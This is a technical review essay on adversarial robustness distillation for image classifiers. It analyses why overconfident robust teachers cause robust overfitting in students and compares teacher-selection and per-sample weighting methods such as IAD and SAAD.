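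They also describe the teachers they used on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as ineffective, but their results there don't fit the definition. The clear failures are all on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the six methods averaged 22.2%, about the same as TRADES (22.32%). On Tiny-ImageNet they averaged 20.7%, against 13.33% for TRADES, so the strong teacher helped a great deal.

Much of the damage also happens late in training. The accuracies seem to come from the last epoch, and the students of ineffective teachers overfit badly before then. Under PGD-20, the student of the Bartoldson WRN-94-16 lost 5.44 points between its best epoch and its last, and the student of the Gowal WRN-28-10 lost 7.01. Their final accuracies averaged 47.17% and 42.03% over three seeds, so they peaked at roughly 52.6% and 49.0%. The student of the Chen WRN-34-20 finished at 54.68%. Early stopping would therefore remove more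 than half, but not all, of the gap between the other two students and this one.

The students in the 2021 experiment lost at most half a point between their best and last checkpoints. So the small decline that Zi and colleagues found may be a different effect from the large failures that Lee and Chung found.

### Is the teacher too large?

Teachers of the same size produced students with different scores, so the gap in capacity can't be the whole explanation. The students of the four WRN-28-10 teachers scored 41.08%, 42.28%, 49.07% and 49.56%. The Sehwag ResNet-18 has the same architecture as the student, so there is no gap, yet its student reached only 45.33%. The Rebuffi WRN-70-16 is about 24 times larger, and its student reached 50.94%.

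Lee and Chung's 2026 paper adds an experiment in which teacher and student share an architecture and the teacher checkpoints come from a single training run, so capacity is the same throughout. The checkpoint from the teacher's most robust epoch reduced overfitting in the student, but a later one, saved after the teacher had itself overfitted, made the student's overfitting worse.

However, size does seem to matter among teachers from the same paper, which probably share most of their training recipe. The larger Bartoldson network gave a worse student than the smaller one (44.07% against 47.59%), and so did the larger Chen network (50.58% against 52.21%). The decline is steepest in the Gowal 2021 family, where students reached 46.61% with the PreActResNet-18 teacher, 41.08% with the WRN-28-10 and, in the 2026 paper, 38.40% with the WRN-70-16. In each family the larger teacher is also the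 more robust one, so these comparisons cannot separate size from strength. How a teacher was trained matters more than its size, but the comparisons suggest that Lee and Chung went too far in 2025 when they concluded that the bottleneck "is not the capacity gap".

### Confident teachers and overfitting

Lee and Chung looked for what distinguishes effective from ineffective teachers and began with predictive entropy, which measures how spread out a network's class probabilities are:

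H(p) = −Σ p log p

With ten classes, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 10 ≈ 2.30, when all are equally likely. A prediction that splits its probability over three classes as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.80, and one that splits it as (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has an entropy of 0.11.

They used PGD-20 to attack trained students on the training images, then measured the entropy of the teachers' predictions on the attacked images. Ineffective teachers had low entropy on most of these images, while effective teachers' entropy varied much more. The ineffective teachers' confident predictions were mostly correct. In a similar test with ten attack steps, the Bartoldson WRN-94-16 classified 98.7% of the images correctly and the Gowal WRN-28-10 99.4%.

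When a teacher is both correct and nearly certain, its soft labels are almost as hard as the labels in plain adversarial training, and the student faces the same risk of robust overfitting. The student of the Gowal WRN-28-10 behaves just like a network trained on hard labels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds, was 40.57% with RSLAD and 40.79% with ARD, no better than the 40.85% from plain adversarial training.

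The Chen networks may be less confident because they were trained with *LTD*, which also uses soft labels.

However, Lee and Chung measured entropy on attacked images, while RSLAD's soft labels come from clean ones. A teacher that stays certain under attack is presumably also certain on clean images, so the measurement is still indirect evidence about RSLAD's labels.

### Adversarial variance

To connect confident labels with overfitting, Lee and Chung split the student's expected loss under attack into parts. Imagine training many students on different samples of the data, with the same teacher, and attacking each of them on the same test image. Let y be the true label, written as a list of probabilities, and ŷ one student's prediction under attack. The "average" student ȳ is the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to sum to 1:

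ȳ = exp(E[log ŷ]) / Z

The expected loss is then

E[CE(y, ŷ)] = −Σ y log y + KL(y || ȳ) + E[KL(ȳ || ŷ)]

The first term is noise in the label, which is zero for a hard label. KL(y || ȳ) is the adversarial bias, the distance between the average student and the truth. The last term is the adversarial variance, which measures how much individual students vary around their average.

The parts add up exactly because ȳ is a geometric mean. For every class, log ȳ differs from the average of log ŷ by the same constant, log Z. Replacing the individual students with their geometric mean therefore lowers the expected loss by −log Z for any label, and the variance term also equals −log Z.

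Suppose there are two students and two classes, and the first class is correct. If the students predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6) under attack, the average student predicts about (0.62, 0.38). The bias is 0.478 and the variance is 0.092, which add up to the expected loss of 0.570.

Lee and Chung split CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 images, distilled a student on each half, and compared the two students' predictions on test images under attack. They repeated this with another random split. The table shows the results for two effective and two ineffective teachers, along with their students' overfitting under PGD-20. The last column is the share of training images that count as transferable, as defined below.

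| Teacher | Student's overfitting | Adversarial variance | Transferable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen WRN-34-10 | 0.15 points | 0.0059 | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi WRN-70-16 | 0.20 points | 0.0267 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson WRN-94-16 | 5.44 points | 0.0834 | 19.9% |
| Gowal WRN-28-10 | 7.01 points | 0.3058 | 14.9% |

The highest variance among the teachers is about 50 times the lowest. Using five random splits instead of two barely changed the estimates. Dividing the data into more and smaller parts raised every estimate but did not change the teachers' order.

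Part of the difference may come from the students' confidence rather than their instability. If both students in the example double their logits, they still predict the same classes, but the variance more than triples, from 0.092 to 0.301. Students that learn from confident labels probably become more confident themselves, which would raise their variance even if they disagreed no more often. The overfitting figures don't have this problem, because they count only correct and incorrect answers.

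### Mixing true labels into a good teacher's output

The 15 teachers differ in size, training data and method, so comparing them cannot show that confidence is what harms the student. Lee and Chung therefore took one effective teacher, the Rebuffi WRN-70-16, and made its labels more confident by mixing in the true label:

target = (1 − α) · T(x) + α · (true label)

The student learns only from the teacher at α = 0 and only from the hard label at α = 1. With α = 0.5, a teacher's prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.85, 0.1, 0.05), and its entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.52. The students' adversarial variance and overfitting both rose steadily as α increased.

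This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the labels get sharper while the teacher, the student and the training method stay the same. Since the teacher's complexity doesn't change, the result also rules out the version of the capacity explanation in which confident labels are harmless and only the teacher's complexity matters.

The result at one end of the experiment was predictable, since training on hard labels was already known to cause overfitting. Mixing in hard labels also changes more than confidence, because it corrects the teacher's mistakes and reduces the information about the other classes. A useful further test would be to soften an ineffective teacher's labels with a higher temperature. If its student then did well, the harm would have come from the teacher's confidence. If not, the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes would be a more likely cause.

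### Transferable adversarial samples

Lee and Chung then asked why some teachers stay so confident on inputs perturbed to fool the student. They answered that these attacks do not transfer, meaning that they have little effect on the teacher.

Let δ_S be the perturbation from attacking the student on an image x, and δ_T the perturbation from attacking the teacher on the same image. The image is a transferable adversarial sample if

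KL(T(x + δ_S) || T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S) || T(x + δ_T))

In words, the teacher's prediction under the student's attack must be closer to its prediction under its own attack than to its clean prediction.

Suppose the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.45, 0.15) under its own attack. If the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction to (0.5, 0.38, 0.12), its divergence is 0.098 from the clean prediction and 0.021 from the prediction under the teacher's own attack, so the image is transferable. If the student's attack moves it only to (0.67, 0.22, 0.11), the divergences are 0.002 and 0.154, and the image is not transferable. The teacher still picks the correct class in both cases, because a transferable sample only has to shift the teacher's prediction in the way the teacher's own attack would, not fool the teacher.

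The share of transferable training images ranges from 98.1% for the Chen WRN-34-10 to 14.9% for the Gowal WRN-28-10. Across all 15 teachers, its correlation with the RSLAD student's robust accuracy is about 0.90, calculated from the published figures. It predicts the student's robust accuracy far better than the teacher's own robustness or size does. The correlation for the logarithm of the teacher's parameter count is only about 0.26.

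### Is transferability a cause or a symptom?

In 2025 Lee and Chung called the lack of transferable samples the main cause of failure, but their experiments don't support such a strong claim.

These measurements come from RSLAD, which runs the teacher only on clean images, so whether the student's perturbations would transfer to the teacher does not affect training. Transferability can therefore only be a marker of something else, most likely the confidence of the labels. It could have a direct effect in AdaAD and IGDM, because both use the teacher's predictions on attacked images.

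Another difficulty is that transferability is measured by attacking an already trained student, so the result depends on how distillation went. A student that has learned to behave like its teacher will tend to share its weaknesses, and attacks on it will transfer better. High transferability could therefore be a consequence of successful distillation. The share of transferable training images varied between students of the same teacher, the Bartoldson WRN-94-16. It was 19.9% in the table and 9.7% after 90 epochs in one experiment. SAAD, which gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain, raised it to 32.6%.

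Lee and Chung also varied the strength of the training attacks, using the Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher. Stronger attacks raised both the share of transferable samples and the student's accuracy under AutoAttack, and the two had a correlation of 0.94. But stronger training attacks make a student more robust anyway, so both could rise without either causing the other.

In the most direct test, Lee and Chung trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs with the Bartoldson WRN-94-16 as the teacher, sorted the images into transferable and non-transferable ones, and then continued training on one group or the other.

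| Training images after epoch 90 | Number | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |

Removing the non-transferable images did not help the student, which suggests that they were not what ruined it. Robust accuracy was 0.42 points lower with only the transferable images than with all images, a difference close to the variation between seeds. It was also about eight points below that of the best teacher's student. The split came ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, after which overfitting usually sets in, so it was early enough to prevent the damage.

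Lee and Chung blame the small number of images, which is reasonable, since adversarial training needs a lot of data. It is impressive that training on the transferable images, fewer than a tenth of the total, worked almost as well as training on the full set, and that training on more than eight times as many non-transferable images worked slightly worse. The student trained on transferable images also avoided the overfitting seen with the non-transferable ones. But the teacher also had higher entropy on the transferable images, so we cannot separate the effect of transferability from that of entropy in this comparison. Training on 4,839 randomly chosen images, and on 4,839 non-transferable images with equally high entropy, would have helped to separate them.

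By 2026, Lee and Chung had changed their minds. They now describe the absence of transferable samples as one of several "symptoms rather than causes". In their new explanation, the teacher's confidence is still central, but the student's capacity matters again, because the harm comes from confident labels on training images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly.

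## Why confident teachers cause overfitting, and how to choose a teacher in advance

Some training images are too hard for a small student to learn robustly. Lee and Chung (2026) argue that the student can match a confident teacher on these images only by memorising irrelevant details, which an attacker can then exploit on new images.

### Images that small networks never learn

The explanation holds only if the same images are hard under every training method. Lee and Chung therefore trained 60 networks for each architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under ten steps of PGD, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

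By this definition, 18% of the CIFAR-10 training images are unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 10% for ResNet-18 and 3% for WRN-34-10. 21,899 images are learnable for ResNet-18, and the networks disagreed on the rest.

The overlap between methods is large. Each method on its own left between 7,511 and 10,464 images that apparently all ten of its ResNet-18s misclassified, and between 50% and 69% of these were common to all six methods. The pattern also appears on other datasets. ResNet-18 had 6,867 unlearnable images on CIFAR-100, and a close relative, PreActResNet-18, had 25,391 out of 100,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. (For WRN-34-10, the paper prints the same pair of counts for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error.)

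Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. By the end, the network fitted nearly all of the shuffled labels, even under attack, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the true labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to contribute almost nothing to performance on the test set.

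It is less clear that limited capacity is the cause. A larger network may have fewer unlearnable images because it has memorised more of them by its best epoch. With plain adversarial training, the number of images that all ten seeds got wrong fell from 13,898 for MobileNetV2 to 2,608 for WRN-34-10. With the Chen WRN-34-10 as teacher, it fell only from 11,926 to 9,682. But that teacher's labels are very flat on hard images, so they do little to train its students to classify those images correctly, and the comparison does not show whether capacity is the cause.

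### A simplified model of the failure

To study how such images could cause overfitting, Lee and Chung analyse a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch contains a signal and the others contain random noise. The class y is +1 or −1. The signal is α·y·u in a learnable image and α·y·v in an unlearnable one, where u and v are perpendicular directions and α is the signal strength. Both features are robust because α is larger than the perturbation limit, so the attacker cannot erase them.

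The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors w₁ to wₘ. Its formula simplifies to

f(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩³

where the sums run over weight vectors and patches. Lee and Chung keep every weight vector perpendicular to v, so the signal in an unlearnable image adds exactly zero to the student's output.

The analysis compares two robust teachers that are both confident and correct on learnable images. On unlearnable images, the uncertain teacher outputs 0, which gives each class a probability of one half, while the confident teacher gives the correct class a high score.

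Let s be the student's score for the correct class on the attacked input and t the teacher's score on the clean one, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turn a score into a probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is then

- σ(s) − σ(t) for distillation
- σ(s) − 1 for a hard label

The two differ by 1 − σ(t), which is less than e⁻ᵗ. At t = 10, the difference is about 0.00005, so a confident teacher's labels have practically the same effect as hard labels.

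Training with hard labels or a confident teacher then goes through these stages:

1. The student learns u. Its scores on learnable images rise, and their gradients shrink towards zero.
2. On unlearnable images the score stays near 0, so the gradient stays near −0.5 and training keeps trying to raise the score.
3. Only the noise patches can raise it, so the weights turn towards the noise in those particular images. Each response enters the output as a cube, which makes this growth slow at first and then faster and faster.
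4. The student now responds strongly to noise patterns that are unrelated to the class. An attacker can add a faint copy of such a pattern to a new image, and many tiny changes add up to a response that outweighs the signal.

With the uncertain teacher, the gradient at s = 0 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the score drifts upwards, the gradient turns positive and training pushes the score back down, so the student's responses to noise stay about as small as they were at the start.

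Lee and Chung prove this in two "dichotomy" theorems, one for plain adversarial training and one for distillation. Together they cover four cases.

| Training method | Unlearnable images in training data | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | Approaches 0 |
| Plain adversarial training | A few | At least almost ½ |
| Distillation from the uncertain teacher | A few | Approaches 0 |
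| Distillation from the confident teacher | A few | At least almost ½ |

An error of ½ is no better than random guessing. The student learns u in all four cases, so learning the right feature is not enough. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher holds only up to a certain training time, but this is longer than the other students need to memorise noise.

### How far the theorems apply

In their theorems, Lee and Chung fix the student's weights so that it cannot detect v. The proofs therefore assume, rather than show, that limited capacity keeps a network from detecting some robust features. They also cover only two-layer networks and two classes.

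The test error counts only learnable images, since the student can do no better than chance on the others. Error on real test sets is much higher. Under PGD-20, ResNet-18s trained with plain adversarial training misclassified 52% of the CIFAR-10 test images at both their best and last epochs.

Some of the numerical conditions are also far from practice. The number of unlearnable images can be at most on the order of log d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is about 8 for an input with 3,072 values, while ResNet-18 had 5,217 unlearnable images. d must also be at least about the square of the number of training images, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. Simulations by Lee and Chung suggest that these conditions are stricter than necessary. With 100 dimensions and 200 training images, students trained with hard labels or the confident teacher still reached 100% robust training accuracy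 and collapsed on the test set, while the uncertain teacher's student kept a high robust test accuracy.

The restriction on the training attack matters more. The attacker can only weaken the signal patch during training, but can change any patch at test time. Lee and Chung argue that failure in such an idealised setting is more significant. But the restriction could also make failure easier, because training never attacks the student's sensitivity to noise, whereas ordinary PGD would. The mechanism may therefore be weaker in real networks than in the model.

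### Evidence from CIFAR-10

In the closest test of the theory on real images, Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18s on learnable CIFAR-10 images, with up to 20% of them replaced by unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, both with plain adversarial training and with the confident Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher. With the Chen WRN-34-10 as teacher, it stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if the student did not fit the unlearnable images. Replacing learnable images also removes useful data, but that probably doesn't explain the drop in the other two cases, because the Chen teacher's student lost the same images.

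Changing the perturbation limit gives a second test, because a weaker attacker makes fewer images unlearnable. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 students distilled from the same two teachers.

| Limit | Unlearnable images | Chen WRN-34-10 student | Gowal WRN-28-10 student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.72 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.56 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.03 |
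| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.62 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.80 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost every image is learnable, which fits the theory. But the gap is already 6.56 points at 4/255, where only 1.3% of images are unlearnable. Either a few unlearnable images cause a lot of harm, or confident labels are also harmful on images that are merely difficult.

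The choice of teacher also matters more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung used five methods to distill two teachers, the Gowal WRN-70-16 and the Chen WRN-34-20. On unlearnable images, the Gowal teacher has an average entropy of 0.059, equivalent to putting about 99% of the probability on one class, while the Chen teacher has 1.882, equivalent to an even guess among six or seven classes. Overfitting is given in points of PGD-20 accuracy.

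| Method | AutoAttack, low-entropy teacher | AutoAttack, high-entropy teacher | Overfitting, low-entropy teacher | Overfitting, high-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

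The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beat the best method with the low-entropy one by almost five points. Average clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.10% and 84.33%.

Overfitting explains only part of the difference. Adding back the accuracy lost to overfitting gives average peaks of about 55.5% and 49.7% under PGD-20, so the gap was already 5.8 points at the best epoch, compared with 12.5 at the end. The theory does not account for this earlier gap, because it has both students learning the same useful feature before one starts to memorise. The two teachers also differ in size and training recipe, which may explain the rest.

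### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Lee and Chung turn the theory into a rule for choosing a teacher, the unlearnable-entropy criterion: prefer the teacher with the highest average entropy on the images that the student cannot learn. Finding those images with 60 networks would cost far more than the distillation itself, so they use one network as a stand-in. The procedure is:

1. Train a network of the student's architecture with plain adversarial training, and save it at its most robust epoch. In their experiments this usually came between epochs 100 and 120.
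2. Attack every training image with ten steps of PGD against this network, and keep the attacked images that it misclassifies.
3. Run each candidate teacher on these attacked images at a temperature of 1, and average the entropy of its predictions.
4. Discard any candidate that is no more robust than the student could become without a teacher.
5. Distil from the remaining candidate with the highest average.

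Step 4 follows their own selection of teachers. It is essential because a network that gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy but can teach the student nothing.

Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, the entropy correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, whether the stand-in was trained with plain adversarial training or with TRADES. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors. The share of transferable samples predicts student robustness about as well as the entropy does, but unlike the entropy, it can't be measured until a student has been trained.

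For 19 independent teachers, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the teachers share a training recipe. Lee and Chung did not compare the criterion with the average entropy over all training images, which would be simpler to compute and might work just as well. The criterion seems good enough for rejecting a bad teacher, but less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

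### Would a higher temperature repair a confident teacher?

If the teacher's confidence causes overfitting, dividing its logits by a temperature above 1 looks like an easy fix. No one seems to have published a test of this on a confident robust teacher with attacked inputs, so the evidence is indirect.

The higher temperature would have to apply only to the teacher. If the student uses it too, the loss is still lowest when the student's logits match the teacher's, which makes the student as confident as the teacher at a temperature of 1. This may have happened in the ARD results above. Lee and Chung kept each method's original settings, which for ARD on CIFAR-10 would mean a temperature of 30 for both networks, and the low-entropy teacher's ARD student still lost 8.04 points to overfitting.

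In the two-class model, softening only the teacher would reduce the harm but not remove it. If the teacher's score is 10 and the temperature is 10, its probability for the correct class falls to 0.73. The gradient on an unlearnable image is then 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23 at the start of training, compared with −0.5 for a hard label. The student would still memorise noise, but more slowly, and only until its own score reached 1.

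On real images, the effect of raising the temperature depends largely on whether the teacher's logits still separate easy images from hard ones. Suppose the correct logit leads the other nine by 12 on an easy image and by 7 on an unlearnable one. The correct class then gets probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.992 at temperature 1, but 0.69 and 0.39 at temperature 4, so the student would learn to be less certain about the hard image. If the leads were equal, a higher temperature would soften both labels equally, much like label smoothing, which did not prevent robust overfitting in Zi and colleagues' experiment.

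The most encouraging result comes from distillation on clean images. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares the usual KL loss with one that matches the teacher's logits directly, which it likens to raising the temperature. Matching logits consistently transferred more robustness, by 25 percentage points with a teacher trained for 100 epochs. That teacher had probably overfitted, since a checkpoint from epoch 40 had the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. Softer targets can evidently recover information from such a teacher, but the student was not trained on attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about robust overfitting.

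The entropy criterion does not work for choosing the temperature, because a high enough temperature brings any teacher's entropy close to the maximum. Choosing the temperature would require training a student at each setting and comparing the students on held-out images.

### Softening the labels that the teacher learns from

Temperature has a better record one step earlier, in training the teacher. The two Chen networks come from *LTD*, short for low temperature distillation, in which Chen and Lee first train a network on clean images without any attacks. They divide its logits by a temperature τ and use the resulting probabilities, p_τ(x), in place of the hard labels in TRADES:

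LTD loss = CE(p_τ(x), f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) || f(x′))

The weight β is about 6. The idea is that a hard label misdescribes an ambiguous image, such as one with features of both a car and a truck. Chen and Lee kept the temperature of the network being trained at 1 throughout to guard against the gradient masking that caused defensive distillation to fail.

They tried a range of temperatures with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10.

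| Labels | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| τ = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| τ = 2 | 84.96% | 54.90% |
| τ = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| τ = 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| τ = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| τ = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| τ = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

Temperatures from 2 to 8 work about equally well, but the method fails above 10. At τ = 15, the network resisted nearly all of the attacks used in training, but AutoAttack fooled it on every example. Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking, which evidently can occur even when the trained network's temperature is fixed at 1. The same failure may occur in other methods that soften a robust teacher's labels.

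Adding adversarial weight perturbation raised the WRN-34-10 to 56.90%, and this version appears to be the RobustBench model that became the best of the 15 teachers. Its entropy on images that are unlearnable for ResNet-18 is 1.906. In the theory, a teacher is uncertain because it cannot detect the hidden feature, but that is probably not the reason here, since other networks of the same architecture fit most of these images. The soft labels are a more likely cause. If so, one can train a large teacher to be suitably uncertain.

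It is uncertain how much LTD improves a teacher, because nobody seems to have distilled from the same network trained with and without it. The nearest comparison is between two RSLAD students. Lee and Chung (2025) distilled one from the LTD-trained Chen WRN-34-10, and it scored 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack than the one Zi and colleagues distilled from an ordinary TRADES WRN-34-10. The training schedules differed, so the gap means little. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Chen WRN-34-10 is the obvious teacher to download. On a dataset without a public equivalent, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES is probably almost as good, and training it with LTD at a temperature between 2 and 5 takes only one extra run of ordinary training.

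## Weighting the teacher sample by sample

Sometimes the teacher is fixed, because only one robust network exists for a dataset or another team supplies it. Its soft labels may still be more useful on some images than on others, so the student can give them more weight on those images. It is hard to decide which labels should get less weight. Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) lowers the weight when the teacher is wrong, and SAAD lowers it when the teacher is too certain. These rules give opposite results on many images.

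### IAD: when the teacher is wrong

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, measured how often a robust teacher correctly classifies images that were perturbed to fool the student. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy fell during distillation. They explain that the teacher was trained on attacks against itself and not on attacks against the student, which get harder as the student improves. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, found the same decline on test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a further drop when the learning rate decreased.

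The decline may not be bad, because it could mean that the student has come to share its teacher's weaknesses. Among the teachers that Lee and Chung tested, those with the most transferable samples had the best students.

Zhu and colleagues divide the training images into three groups. If the teacher classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly, the student should follow the teacher. If the teacher is right only on the clean version, the student should also take its own clean prediction into account. If the teacher is wrong on both, the student should rely on its own clean prediction alone. The loss replaces these groups with a continuous weight:

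α = (probability that the teacher gives the correct class on x′)^β

In its simplest form the loss is then

α · KL(T(x) || S(x′)) + (1 − α) · KL(S(x) || S(x′))

The second part is the KL term from TRADES. The student's own predictions are too unreliable to learn from early in training, so α stays at 1 for a warm-up period, which lasts 60 of the 200 epochs in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

The version of IAD that Zhu and colleagues build on ARD keeps the first term, the teacher's, at full weight and adds the second. When they also scaled the first term by α, a ResNet-18 student reached 83.33% clean accuracy and 51.77% under PGD-20, compared with 82.09% and 52.14% at full weight. Keeping the full weight makes sense because α measures how reliable the teacher's prediction is on the attacked image, while ARD's target is the teacher's prediction for the clean image, which the attack doesn't change.

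A second version of IAD does use the teacher's prediction for the attacked image and scales that term by α. This scaling alone raised accuracy under PGD-20 by only 0.13 points.

The exponent β controls how quickly the weight falls. The main experiments use 0.1, which keeps α high. α is 0.93 when the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and still 0.63 when that probability is 0.01. Raising β to 1 without a warm-up increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.75% to 52.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.70% to 80.79%. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed (48.53% to 48.61%). Giving the second term a constant weight of 1 on every image raised PGD-20 accuracy further, to 54.14%, but slightly lowered clean accuracy again. Adding a TRADES term therefore seems to matter more than adjusting its weight image by image.

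IAD's gains over ARD were small from the start. With a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 as the teacher of another ResNet-18, Zhu and colleagues report 50.17% accuracy under AutoAttack for IAD and 49.92% for ARD. With a teacher from plain adversarial training, the figures were 48.66% and 48.05%. Later comparisons found little or no gain. When *CARD* reran both methods on CIFAR-10 with two teachers and two student architectures, IAD scored between 0.61 points below ARD and 0.09 points above it. On CIFAR-100, IAD was ahead by 0.34 and 0.38 points. Across the 15 public teachers that Lee and Chung tested, both methods average 45.2%.

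### SAAD: when the teacher is too certain

SAAD multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image:

w = H(T(x′))

The weight multiplies the sum of AdaAD's loss and the IGDM term. Lee and Chung wanted to give more weight to transferable samples, but identifying those exactly means attacking the teacher too, which takes a lot of computation when the network is large. They noticed that attacking a teacher usually raises its entropy. If the student's attack also leaves the teacher uncertain, it has probably had a similar effect to attacking the teacher directly.

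They support this with a lower bound. An image counts as transferable if a certain score is at least zero, and they prove that

score ≥ H(T(x′)) + log m

where m is the smallest class probability in the teacher's prediction under its own attack. They concede that the bound can be useless for very confident teachers, for which m is tiny. In fact it can never identify transferable samples in practice. With C classes, m is at most 1/C and the entropy is at most log C, so the right-hand side reaches zero only if both predictions are perfectly uniform.

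The measurements are more convincing. For the Gowal WRN-28-10 teacher, entropy separated transferable from non-transferable training images with an AUC of 0.772, so a randomly chosen transferable image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

SAAD also makes sense without any appeal to transferability, because a small weight on a confident label weakens the push to memorise noise.

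### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. The table shows the weights for four possible teacher outputs on the attacked image.

| Teacher's output | IAD's α with β = 1 | IAD's α with β = 0.1 | SAAD's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.11 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
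| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

When the teacher is right and nearly certain, IAD treats its label as fully reliable, while SAAD almost discards it. When the teacher is right but uncertain, IAD with an exponent of 1 halves the label's weight, while SAAD gives it the highest weight. The two rules clearly agree only when the teacher is confidently wrong.

IAD protects the student from misleading teacher labels, but it does not correct for labels that are correct but too sharp. It may even make that problem worse, because when the teacher is unsure about an image, IAD mixes in the student's own prediction on the clean image, which can be almost as confident as a hard label. Soft labels do the most to prevent overfitting on these images. SAAD protects against overconfident labels but ignores which class is correct, so it gives the wrong output (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) about seven times the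 weight of the confident correct one.

For strong modern teachers, overconfidence is the more common failure. Lee and Chung attacked trained students on the CIFAR-10 training images and selected the 20% of images on which the teacher had the highest entropy. The Bartoldson WRN-94-16 and Gowal WRN-28-10 teachers still classified more than 94% of these correctly. Lee and Chung also added to SAAD a correction from another method, DGAD, that swaps the probabilities of the predicted and correct classes whenever the teacher is wrong. Accuracy under AutoAttack went from 50.35% to 50.07%, so the teacher's few mistakes were doing no measurable harm.

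IAD doesn't help students whose teacher is almost always right on the attacked images, because α is then close to 1 nearly everywhere and IAD turns into ARD. With the Bartoldson WRN-94-16 as the teacher, students reached 41.80% with IAD and 41.66% with ARD.

IAD's rule is more likely to help when the teacher is hardly more robust than the student or makes many mistakes on the dataset. Zhu and colleagues designed it for such cases, with teachers no larger than their students. Nobody seems to have tested SAAD with a teacher that is often wrong.

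### SAAD's results

All figures in the table are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds. The IGDM column shows results for AdaAD with the IGDM term, the same combined loss that SAAD weights.

| Student and dataset | Teacher | TRADES, no teacher | ARD | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson WRN-94-16 | 46.46% | 41.66% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gowal WRN-28-10 | 46.46% | 40.79% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
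| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson WRN-94-16 | 46.50% | 41.24% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Gowal WRN-28-10 | 46.50% | 41.47% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wang WRN-70-16 | 22.32% | 20.84% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Wang WRN-28-10 | 13.33% | 19.90% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

On CIFAR-10, distilling from either teacher without weights gives a worse student than TRADES, while SAAD gives a student two to four points better than TRADES. With the 73.71% Bartoldson teacher, the ResNet-18 student trained with SAAD had a clean accuracy of 84.27%, about the same as with the other distillation methods.

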